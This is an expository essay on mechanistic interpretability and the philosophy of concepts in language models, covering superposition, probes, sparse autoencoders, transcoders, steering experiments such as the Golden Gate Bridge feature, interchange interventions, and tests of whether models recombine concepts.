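If a sum of neurons can work better than any one of them, it makes sense to look for directions in activation space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a layer's activation vector *h* is roughly a sum of such directions:

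h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Each *w* is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, meaning a property of the input, and each *f* measures how strongly that feature is present. For a passage in French about a bridge, *h* would include the French direction plus the bridge direction, each scaled by its *f*. A weak version of the hypothesis is that networks represent some concepts in this way, and a strong version is that they represent all concepts in this way. Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that the strong version is false for some models.

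A single neuron is a direction that lies along one axis. Suppose a network uses two neurons to store two features at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, although the features do not interfere with each other. So polysemantic neurons can simply be a sign that we are measuring along the wrong axes.

They can also be a sign that space is short. A layer with 4,000 units has room for at most 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably has to distinguish many more things than that. Superposition is the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions, by letting their directions overlap. Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied it in 2022 in small networks trained to squeeze features into a few dimensions and recover them. One arrangement that these networks learned puts three features in a plane,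 at 120 degrees to one another:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

In this example, the features are bridges, French and the past tense. Each has its own direction, and the dot product of any two of these directions is −½. We can read a feature off the activation vector by taking the dot product of the vector with that feature's direction (multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results), then setting any negative result to zero.

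| Features present | Activation vector | Readings before clipping | Readings after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges at 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Bridges at 1, French at 1 | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| Bridges at 1, French at 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, clipping removes the interference and the reading is exact. When two equally strong features are present, each reads at half strength, and a weak feature present with a strong one reads as zero. If all three are equally strong, they cancel out, and no method of reading could distinguish this case from an empty input.

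Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. If each of the three features appears independently in 1 text in 100, about 3 texts in 100 contain at least one of them, but only about 3 in 10,000 contain two or more.

The method of reading matters as well. When only two of the features are present, just one combination could have produced the vector, so a more sophisticated method could recover both strengths exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory and methods, reports that a single linear readout that works for every combination needs a layer whose width grows nearly with the square of the number of features active at once. A procedure that searches for the shortest list of features that would produce the vector can work with a width that grows roughly in proportion to that number.

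Researchers can count the features in a small artificial network because they choose them, but nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model. Gurnee and colleagues took their results on compound words as evidence of superposition, but did not try to show that the model had more features than neurons. Sharkey and colleagues left open whether the superposition hypothesis is true or only useful.

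### Probes

If a researcher already knows which concept she is looking for, she can train a probe. To look for bridges, she might collect a thousand passages about bridges and a thousand about other things, run each through the model, and save the activation vector from one layer. A linear probe turns each vector *h* into a probability that the passage is about a bridge:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v·h + c)))

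Training adjusts the direction *v* and the number *c* until *p* is high for the bridge passages and low for the others, while the model's weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on passages not used in training. If it does well, *v* is a candidate for B. A simpler method skips the training and subtracts the average vector for the other passages from the average for the bridge passages.

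A high score shows that a linear readout can get information about bridges from that layer, but not that the network itself ever does so. Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained probes on a transformer processing records of chess games. The transformer had random weights, so it had learned nothing about chess. Their probes still scored 0.89 out of 1 at telling whether a player could castle, because castling rights correlate with the move number and with the way people write games down. Similarly, if the bridge passages mention rivers more often than the others do, *v* may partly be a direction for rivers, and the researcher won't notice until she tests it on a passage about a viaduct over a dry valley.

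A low probe score is also hard to interpret, because the network could use a feature that a linear probe largely misses. Suppose a network stores two rare features, each either 0 or 1, in opposite directions along a single line, so that *h* = f₁ − f₂. Shi and colleagues show that no linear probe can account for more than half of the variation in the first feature, however rare the features are. But setting negative values of *h* to zero recovers that feature except when both occur together, and the network's later layers can do this.

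### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that a researcher trains on the saved activation vectors of the first, and it tries to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In its original form it has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

z = max(0, Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

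loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The encoder takes the activation vector *h* and decides how strongly to switch on each entry in the dictionary. Researchers call these entries latents, because whether they match the model's own features is still to be shown. The decoder multiplies each latent's strength by its direction, a column of *D* with length 1, and adds up the results to get a reconstruction ĥ. (*b* and *c* are constants that training also adjusts.)

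The squared term in the loss measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. With that term alone, a dictionary with more entries than the layer has dimensions could copy every vector perfectly without finding anything useful. The other term is a penalty that grows with the total strength of the latents, so training favors reconstructing each vector from few directions. λ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up to use fewer directions. If λ is too high, the loss is lowest when every latent is zero.

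After training, a researcher looks at the passages that activate a latent most strongly and describes what they share. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from a dictionary of this kind. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were ever active. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, so the number of active latents is not a count of the model's concepts. "Gemma Scope", which presents a public collection of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, warns that 30 million latents would not be evidence of 30 million features.

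The descriptions also need checking, because people find patterns easily. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an older language model. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 82% for randomly chosen directions and 14% for randomly chosen sentences. Automated scoring has a similar weakness. Shi and colleagues report that descriptions predicted the latents' activity with a score of 0.87 for autoencoders with parts frozen at random values, or kept close to them, and 0.90 for fully trained ones.

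Tests with a known answer are more informative. Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders on the activations of a transformer that had learned chess from game records, then tried to reconstruct the board from the autoencoders' latents. The best autoencoders scored 0.85, while those trained on a transformer with random weights scored 0.01, so the method does detect something the transformer learned in training. But linear probes, which are trained to find specified features of the board, scored 0.98 on the same activations, so the autoencoders missed some of the board information that was there.

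### How dictionaries go wrong

A bigger dictionary often splits one latent into several. A latent for bridges might give way to separate latents for suspension bridges, footbridges and railway bridges. The model may really draw these distinctions, and Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether splitting is a fault at all. But it can also happen when there is nothing finer to find. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues considered artificial data with exactly two underlying features. A dictionary of 1,000 latents, with directions picked at random, achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. (Dictionaries that are too small have the opposite problem and merge features that tend to occur together, such as bridges and rivers.)

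Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the model has a direction w₁ for bridges and, at right angles to it, a direction w₂ for what is specific to the Golden Gate Bridge. A passage about that bridge then produces w₁ + w₂. A dictionary with one latent for each direction would activate both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2. If the Golden Gate latent instead points halfway between w₁ and w₂, it can reconstruct the sum equally well on its own, and the penalty falls to √2, or about 1.41. The general "bridge" latent then stays off for the Golden Gate Bridge but responds to every other bridge.

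David Chanin and colleagues, who described this effect, found a case in Gemma 2. One latent activated on words beginning with S but not on "short", which activated a latent for that specific word instead. When they switched off the "short" latent, the model's preference for the correct first letter fell sharply, and no other latent had nearly as large an effect.

Absorption can mislead us about a model's concepts. Someone who took the bridge latent to be the model's concept BRIDGE would wrongly conclude that the model does not class the Golden Gate as a bridge. In the example, the model's own bridge direction was active, and only the dictionary left it out. A newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, reduces the problem by making a small first part of the dictionary reconstruct the activations on its own, so its general latents can't depend on the more specialized ones in the rest. On one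 spelling task, involving first letters in Gemma 2, this cut the rate of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 but slightly reduced accuracy.

Some features don't lie along a single direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that the days of the week and the months each form a circle in a plane inside GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. If the days are evenly spaced, Tuesday and Sunday have the same value along the direction for Monday, so telling them apart takes both coordinates of the plane. An autoencoder can only cover such a shape with many latents, each responding to its own stretch of the curve. On the curve for years in Llama 3.1, most of the dictionaries that Usha Bhalla and colleagues tested had some latents for decades and others for the last digit. An accurate description of one of these latents can still leave out the shape it belongs to. The circle may not be the basic unit either, because a network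 that compressed twelve related month features into a small space would produce a similar circle.

Dictionaries also leave out some of the information in a network's activations. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Dictionaries trained from different random starting points can differ, so it is unclear whether any one of them is correct.

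### The methods in late 2026

In a January 2025 review, Sharkey and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other groups described sparse dictionary learning as the most popular way to break a network into parts without labels. Older techniques such as principal component analysis had fallen out of favour because they cannot find more directions than a layer has dimensions. Sharkey and colleagues were already critical of sparse autoencoders, and later results have narrowed what these are useful for.

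Sparse autoencoders have done badly at finding concepts that a researcher can name in advance. When Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared detectors for 500 concepts in Gemma 2, probes and differences of averages both beat autoencoder latents. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested conditions in which a ready-made dictionary ought to help, such as scarce or mislabelled data, but ordinary probes did better on average in every condition. A probe is therefore the better tool for a concept like BRIDGE. Autoencoders can still suggest concepts that nobody had thought of, though Shi and colleagues point out that these comparisons did not measure how useful this is. Many newer autoencoders drop the original penalty, which also makes latent values too low, and limit the number of active latents more directly.

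For tracing how a model gets from one representation to the next, many researchers now use transcoders. A transcoder's dictionary resembles an autoencoder's, but it reads what goes into a layer of ordinary units and predicts what comes out, so it stands in for the layer's calculation. This makes connections between latents easy to compute. The direct contribution of an active latent *i* to a later latent *j* is:

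(strength of *i*) × (output direction of *i* · input direction of *j*)

The part in the second brackets is the same for every input, so a researcher can calculate it from the transcoders' weights alone. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 latents each to study the open Qwen-3 models. Findings differ on whether transcoders are less accurate than autoencoders. The Gemma Scope team found that they were, while *DifFRACT* (2026) found them equal or slightly better at every point it compared in an image generator.

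In 2024, Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced cross-layer transcoders, whose latents each read from one layer and contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used them in 2025 to trace the workings of an 18-layer model. Weighted by strength, 61% of the influence running from input to output passed only through latents, compared with 37% for ordinary transcoders. The rest passed through error terms, which stand for whatever the dictionary failed to capture. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers reached an explanation they found satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers are still refining the method, for instance in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which varies how many latents may be active in each layer.

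Autoencoders and transcoders both analyze activations, although a network stores its concepts in its weights. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights into simple pieces, so that only a few matter for any one input. In 2026 Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a language model of about 67 million parameters. When they varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, the number in use grew with the size of the dictionary. The stable count is encouraging because a count that doesn't depend on the researcher's choice of size is more likely to reflect the model. But the model was very small by current standards, and the researchers could still find combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal drastically changed its output.

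The Jacobian lens, another 2026 method, finds directions without training a dictionary. For each word in the model's vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how small changes in a layer's activations would affect, on average, the chance of the model producing that word then or later, and used the result as a direction. The best 16 directions typically captured only 6 to 7% of the variation in a concept's activation vector. Yet when they swapped that part for the matching part of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. An autoencoder trained to reconstruct activations gives most weight to whatever varies most, but these results suggest that a small share of the variation can affect the model's answers more than the rest does. Shi and colleagues found no independent replication, and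 the models are not public.

Nobody can check directly which of these methods finds a model's true features without a list of those features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) addresses this by building a model whose neurons serve as the list, so the correct features are known in advance. A method that succeeds on this model may still fail on an ordinary one.

Some researchers have gone back to studying single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", and cites other recent work in which surprisingly few neurons accounted for a language model's behaviour on a task. Learned features still score higher than neurons on interpretability. Early researchers were wrong to expect one neuron for every concept, but if many learned features match single neurons, later researchers may have been too quick to assume that hardly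 any concept has one.

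## What shows that a network uses the representation that was found?

A probe or a dictionary can find a candidate for B, a state that is active when a text is about bridges, but the rest of the network may not use that state. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example from Nicholas Shea. Suppose the neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in colour, and the differences happen to match some pattern in her surroundings. The colours don't represent that pattern, because nothing in the brain reacts to the colour of a neuron.

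Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann met a related difficulty when they trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of Meta's LLaMA. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, reports that the probes were right between 72% and 97% of the time, but that their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance. The probes had probably found something that correlates with truth only in a narrow range of sentences. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark later built new sets of statements and also intervened on the model. According to Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, changing the activations along the direction that the probe had found made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false, an effect that a probe's accuracy alone could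 not have shown. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, note that "mechanistic interpretability" strictly means research into causes, although many researchers now use the term for any study of a model's internals.

### Four accounts of use

Freiesleben's definition requires more than correlation, because a part of a network must both be active for a concept's instances and affect the network's predictions. For example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and if removing it leaves the network unable to solve ordinary addition problems. Freiesleben uses "represents" the way we say that the *m* in Newton's law of gravity represents mass, so a part could meet his conditions without being anything like a component of a thought.

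In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed that a pattern of activations represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Herrmann and Levinstein note in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that Harding had linguistic properties in mind, such as whether a noun is singular or plural.

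Yetman gives four conditions, which he takes to be jointly sufficient without claiming that each is necessary. For B and bridges they are:

- **Information:** B reduces uncertainty about bridges.
- **Exploitability:** the network can adjust its bridge-related behaviour to B in a way that fits what B is about. Someone who can only use a map of Toronto to soak up spilled milk doesn't meet this condition.
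- **Behaviour:** using the information enables robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances.
- **Role:** B is one of the causes in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

The standard measure for the information condition is mutual information, the difference between the uncertainty about bridges before and after looking at B:

I = H(bridge) − H(bridge | B)

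Suppose half the passages in a test concern bridges, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If B indicates the right answer for 90% of passages of each kind, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so B carries about 0.53 bits. Yetman's condition requires only a figure above zero, which almost any state would satisfy, so whether a state qualifies depends mostly on the other three conditions.

He takes a successful probe as evidence that the information is present and that the network can use it. If a small linear probe can read the information, he argues, a far more complex network can too, just as an adult can follow a trail of clues that a child can follow. But a trained network's weights are fixed, and its later layers may never have learned to read the direction the probe found. The probe therefore shows only that a network of this kind could use the information.

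Williams considers structure, such as a pattern of distances between activation vectors that mirrors a pattern in the world. He requires that the network's processing be causally sensitive to the internal pattern, and that the match between the two patterns explain the network's success at some task. The neuron colours fail the first requirement. To illustrate the second, he imagines that distances in a frog's neural activity happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain may be sensitive to the distances in its own activity, but their match with the asteroids doesn't explain how the frog catches flies.

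| What the account requires | Freiesleben | Harding | Yetman | Williams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A match with the thing represented | The part activates for instances | The pattern carries information | The state carries information | Internal relations mirror external ones |
| An effect on the system | Removing or altering the part changes predictions | The system uses the information for a task | The state helps cause robust behaviour | Processing is sensitive to the internal relations |
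| A link to success | Not required | Not a separate criterion | Rejected | The match explains success at a task |
| The possibility of error | Not a separate condition | Required | Not required | Not a separate condition |

Yetman rejects the link to success because someone can use a good map and still fail reliably. A driver who always holds her map of Toronto the wrong way round gets lost every time, though it is still a map of Toronto. The example is less damaging to Williams than it looks, because a paper map gets its content from the people who made it, however badly a driver uses it. Nobody gave B its content in that way, and Williams relies partly on success to settle what a state is about.

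Success also depends on what the task is. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be failing at naming capitals but succeeding at predicting text. Williams, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, uses the model's training to decide which task it is performing.

Yetman argues against Harding's criterion that a representation must be capable of error, because inaccuracy needn't cause failure. A map that is right only about the highways will serve a driver who never leaves them. This is a good reason to distinguish misrepresentation from failure, but the map still misrepresents the side streets, so it meets Harding's criterion. The criterion is worth keeping for concepts, because a state that could never be wrong about bridges would not be about bridges.

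Harding also ties each representation to a particular task, while Yetman thinks a representation should help explain behavior across tasks, as having a map helps explain every journey its owner makes across the city. Yetman's version seems to fit concepts better, because a state that only helped a model translate the word "bridge" would be a poor candidate for the concept BRIDGE.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

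In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic went beyond correlation with the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to a range of texts and images about the bridge, which showed its sensitivity. A feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would have responded to them too, so the researchers also tested its specificity and found that it activated most strongly only when the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz point out that such a feature may still respond weakly to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks.

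The researchers then turned to steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding to or fixing an internal direction while it runs. The sparse autoencoder gives the feature a strength *z* at each point in the text. To fix the strength at some other value *k*, a researcher replaces the activation vector *h* with

h + (k − z)d

where *d* is the feature's direction. Setting *k* to zero turns the feature off. Templeton and colleagues set it to ten times the highest value that the feature reached in normal running.

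Before the change, when asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was an AI and had none. Afterwards it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour, its towers and its cables. It also brought conversations on other subjects back to the bridge. For a limited time, Anthropic let the public talk to a model steered this way, called Golden Gate Claude. Other features had similar effects. Yetman reports that the model normally named physics as the most interesting science, but named neuroscience when the researchers raised the activation of a feature for brain sciences.

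Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature is a causal lever that the system "actively exploits". The experiment supports the first half of this better than the second. It shows that the direction can cause talk about the bridge. It doesn't show that the model relies on the direction when somebody asks an ordinary question about San Francisco, because in normal running the later layers never receive a signal of that strength. Suppose the feature never rises above 5, and a later unit computes

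activation = max(0, z − 6)

In normal operation, this unit stays at zero whatever the feature's value. When a researcher fixes the feature at 50, the unit's activation rises to 44 and begins to affect the output. Some of Golden Gate Claude's behavior could have come through connections like this one. Its claim to be a bridge is a likely candidate, because the feature's normal function gives no reason to expect that claim.

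Still, the outcome is some evidence about normal function. An arbitrary push of that size would probably have produced gibberish, but this one produced fluent and mostly accurate details about a particular bridge. That would be unlikely if the later layers had not already connected the direction with facts about the bridge.

Milder interventions would test normal function more directly. A researcher could turn the feature off while the model answers questions about the Golden Gate Bridge, or vary it within its usual range and see whether the answers change by degrees. Removing a state should also impair the ability it is thought to support. In Yetman's example, a state carries information about parts of speech. If removing it makes the model confuse dogs with horses but leaves its grammar intact, the model was not using the state for grammar. Harding adds a control for states that carry information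 about several things at once. After an intervention on the information B carries about bridges, a probe for something else, such as rivers, should give roughly the same readings as before.

If turning a feature off changes nothing, the model may still have been using it, because something else may be sufficient to produce the same result. For example, a house set on fire by burning grease and lightning at the same moment would have burned down with either one alone. Neural networks contain many backups of this kind. Yetman replies that researchers can rerun a network as often as they like, removing a different cause each time. They would also have to remove the suspected causes together, because if either cause is sufficient, removing only one leaves the result unchanged, just as if neither mattered.

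A network may also use a representation only some of the time. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that editing Othello-GPT's internal board changed the moves it predicted. They also found that late in a game, the model often computes its next move before it computes the state of the board. Nearly every empty square is a legal move by then, so the model can do without the board. An experimenter who tested only endgames might conclude that the model doesn't use its board representation.

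Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues also compared steering methods in AxBench (2025), the benchmark in which sparse autoencoders did badly at detecting concepts in Gemma 2. Prompting the model for the concept worked better than any method that intervened on activations. Fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights with further training, came next, and autoencoders were again uncompetitive. Differences of averages detected concepts well but steered less effectively than prompting, so a direction that detects a concept well need not be a good way to produce it.

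AxBench ranks methods of control, so it is only indirect evidence about whether a model uses a representation. A prompt works through the model's internal states, possibly including the one that a researcher failed to steer with. Still, the result weakens the argument from striking demonstrations. A latent that steers poorly may point in a slightly wrong direction or cover only part of what the model uses. Choosing directions for their effect on the output, as the Jacobian lens does, can reduce that risk.

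### Swapping states between inputs

An interchange intervention replaces an internal state with the state the same network had on another input, so it avoids invented values such as ten times the maximum. For example, a researcher might suspect that a network that has learned to add three numbers, *a* + *b* + *c*, first computes *a* + *b*, stores the result at some site in a middle layer, and then adds *c*. She runs the network on a base input of 1, 2, 3 and gets 6. She then runs it on a source input of 4, 5, 6 and records the state of the site. Then she runs the base input again with the source state swapped in at that site. If the site carries *a* + *b*, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

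An output of 12 fits her hypothesis, but it also fits two others. Each number in the source is 3 higher than its counterpart in the base, so the output would be 12 if the site carried the sum of any two of the numbers. With a source of 2, 4, 7, the output would be different for each pair.

| What the site carries | Output with source 4, 5, 6 | Output with source 2, 4, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
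| a | 9 | 7 |
| b | 9 | 8 |
| c | 9 | 10 |
| a + b | 12 | 9 |
| a + c | 12 | 11 |
| b + c | 12 | 12 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 13 |

The researcher's hypothesis is a small causal model with one intermediate variable, *s* = *a* + *b*, and an output of *s* + *c*. A small model like this is a causal abstraction of the network if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the network. To test this, she matches *s* to a site in the network. For every pair of inputs, replacing the site's state on one input with its state on the other must change the network's output exactly as the same replacement of *s* changes the small model's output. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the general theory as holding that a coarser causal model can be a faithful simplification of the true one. In practice, researchers try many pairs and report how often the network and the small model agree. More than one small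 model may pass, since a site that held *a* and *b* separately would give the same outputs as one that held their sum.

The same method could test B. The base input might be a description of a bridge over a river followed by several questions, and the source input a similar description of a pier. If the site encodes the kind of structure described, swapping in its state from the pier text should change the answer about whether a lorry can reach the far bank, but not the answers about the structure's age and the river's name. The network produced the swapped-in state itself, but that state may clash with what other parts of the network still carry from the original text. Even this intervention can therefore create a situation that would never arise in normal running.

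Jack Merullo and colleagues ran a similar test with capital cities. They found that when models answered a question about Poland's capital, a vector added in certain layers turned a state that would have produced "Poland" into one that produced "Warsaw". They then added that vector while the model was processing other countries. A state for China now led to "Beijing", and one for Somalia to "Mogadishu". Williams cites this as the kind of evidence that causal sensitivity calls for, because it concerns a relation between states and not just a single state. But the evidence is mixed, because the right capital often moved up the model's ranking of likely words without becoming its answer, and in 37% of cases the added vector had no effect.

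### Whether behaviour should come first

All these experiments judge an internal state by what happens to the model's output, usually on a narrow set of prompts. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that this is too weak a basis for claims that a model has beliefs, desires or intentions. Researchers often support such claims by finding an internal state and checking it against a list of features. For belief, Friedman and Duede use the list from Herrmann and Levinstein, who hold that the states should be mostly true, fit together, occur across subject areas and guide what the system does.

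Friedman and Duede object that acceptances would often pass the same tests. To accept something is to treat it as true for some practical purpose, whether or not one believes it. An engineer setting a weight limit, for example, may assume that a bridge is weaker than she believes it is. Acceptance changes with the stakes, while belief changes with the evidence, so telling them apart requires varying both and observing what the system does. A probe trained on statements labelled true or false cannot distinguish acceptance from belief.

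They draw a parallel with neuroscience, where John Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that studying neural circuits without studying behaviour would not explain how brains produce it. One of Krakauer's examples is the weakly electric fish, which finds objects in the dark by sensing distortions in its own electric field. Researchers had been applying signals that covered the whole fish. They realised only after watching fish catch prey that such signals were mostly communication, and that prey produced much narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

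For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the prompts, tools, earlier conversation and training. They also recommend severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability being tested. They cite work by Jiayi Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on matters such as banning single-use plastics and gave them related choices, such as which utensils to use. Both the stated views and the choices shifted after the models had debated or read about the subject.

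The main argument for internal methods is that behaviour cannot show how a system works. Goldstein and Levinstein think access to a model's internals gives us an advantage we lack with people. Yetman imagines Maha, who gets from work to her children's school by a route she has never taken. She may have a map, but she may also have tried every road, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to lead there. If she fails to arrive, she may still have a perfect map but have met a closed road. Williams and colleagues likewise accept that many different algorithms can produce the same answers, but they think it misleading to set internal and behavioural methods against each other, because an internal part helps to explain something only once researchers have shown how it affects the system's behaviour.

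Behavioural tests can reveal that a model gets high scores partly by using a shortcut. BERT did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, partly by using the rule that a sentence implies any other made from its words. Thomas McCoy and colleagues showed this by writing examples on which the rule fails. They didn't have to examine the model's internals, but they had to suspect the shortcut before they could design a test for it.

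Friedman and Duede's best argument is about which situations researchers test. It applies to internal methods as well as behavioural ones, since a researcher could raise the stakes or change the evidence and take readings from inside the model each time. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods are worth pursuing but deny that they are the largest part of the story. They may be right about beliefs and desires, which involve dispositions that show up across many situations. Their view is less convincing for concepts, unless concepts are just abilities. A model might handle route planning, riddles and engineering questions about bridges with one shared representation or with three unconnected ones, and its answers could be the same either way. Researchers could distinguish these cases by intervening on a single candidate state during each task, provided they also checked for backups.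 To choose the tasks, they would still need to pay the attention to behaviour that Friedman and Duede ask for.

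## Do trained models pass the tests for possessing concepts?

A state inside a network can represent bridges, and affect how the network answers questions about them, without being a concept. Similarly, English speakers tell /r/ from /l/ using a representation that they can't think with. On most accounts, having a concept therefore also requires being able to recombine it with others, apply it consistently, or hold it in mind while reasoning.

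### Recombination

Evans's generality constraint requires a thinker to be able to combine any of her concepts of objects with any of her concepts of properties. Most versions exempt combinations that make no sense, such as a bridge being a prime number. A thinker who has learned concepts of 100 objects and 50 properties could have up to 5,000 simple thoughts from only 150 concepts.

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used a similar observation against neural networks. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this systematicity, and explained it by supposing that the two thoughts consist of the same symbols in a different order. They argued that a network might learn to represent both thoughts but could just as easily learn only one, so the fact that it is a network doesn't explain why the two abilities go together. If the network implements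 a system of symbols, then that system is the explanation. This argument is about how to explain recombination, and it doesn't rule out that networks recombine concepts. A network could satisfy Evans's constraint because training on ordinary text favoured reusable parts, even if nothing in its design required them.

Behavioural tests have given mixed results. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, tested twelve open models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, on inferences about adjectives and nouns. Some questions were about whether an adjective leaves the noun's meaning intact. For example, a runner who set a new record set a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief. Others were about whether an adjective still applies when the noun is replaced by a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.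 The test also included questions to catch models that draw such inferences too freely, such as inferring that a turncoat is a coat because a trench coat is.

Neither greater size nor instruction tuning (further training on following instructions) reliably helped. On the questions like the one about the thief, the smaller Llama 2 model's score fell from 78 to 18 out of 100 after instruction tuning. On the questions about broader categories, no model scored above 43, and five of the twelve scored exactly 33.33. A model that always gave the same answer would get that score if half the right answers were "yes", because the measure, weighted F1, would average 2/3 for that answer and 0 for the other. These five models may not have been doing the task at all, in which case their scores are little evidence of whether they can combine RED with VEHICLE.

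Dhar and colleagues also trained linear probes on the models' activations at every fifth layer to predict the right answers to the first two kinds of question. The probes did better than chance in every model, usually best in the middle layers, and their scores changed little with model size or instruction tuning. They conclude that the models encode compositional information but don't reliably express it in their answers. That may be right, but a probe could also succeed by detecting the word "alleged", even if the model hadn't combined it with anything. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the models use the information the probes found.

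Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran a causal test on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used the Jacobian lens, which gives each word in the model's vocabulary a direction in each layer. Their prompts asked for different facts about the same country, such as its capital, main language and continent. When they swapped the direction for "France" with the direction for "China" in the middle layers, in the same way for each prompt, the model answered with China's capital, language and continent. They repeated this with months, animals and number words, using four kinds of question for each category. The answer that fit the new item ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

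In the successful trials, several operations could use the same representation, and each gave the correct result for China. This is close to what Evans and Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. But four questions per category cover only a small part of what the model can represent, and about half the trials failed even at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original item was only weakly present along its lens direction. Swaps worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers elsewhere or represents them in directions the lens misses, so a failed swap doesn't show that the model can't recombine the concept.

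Another of the experiments gives some evidence that these directions represent concepts rather than words, although the lens finds them by their tendency to make the model produce particular words. When a prompt in Chinese asked for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Swapping their directions for those of "long" and "longer" changed the model's answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long". So the direction for an English word carried something the model could also express in Chinese.

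Some philosophers require much less than Evans did. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge 2024) draws on two such accounts, both originally about animals. Elisabeth Camp requires that a creature be able to recombine its representations systematically and use them when what they represent isn't present. She imagines a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and a third always as a threat. Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels require a "minimal semantic net". To have the concept RED, a creature needs a contrasting colour concept and at least two contrasting concepts of another kind, such as shapes, that it can combine with the colours. They credited such a net to Alex, a parrot that could report whether unfamiliar objects matched in colour or shape.

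The country swaps are good evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can recombine some representations as much as these accounts require. There is also some evidence on Camp's other condition. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. As it wrote "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first in several layers. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 during the same task, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". The citrus result is weaker evidence than the arithmetic one, because merely mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. In the arithmetic test, neither value appeared in the instruction or the copied text.

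### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Recombining concepts is weak evidence of having them if a system defines a concept one way and uses it another. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models often do this, and that exams written for people fail to detect it.

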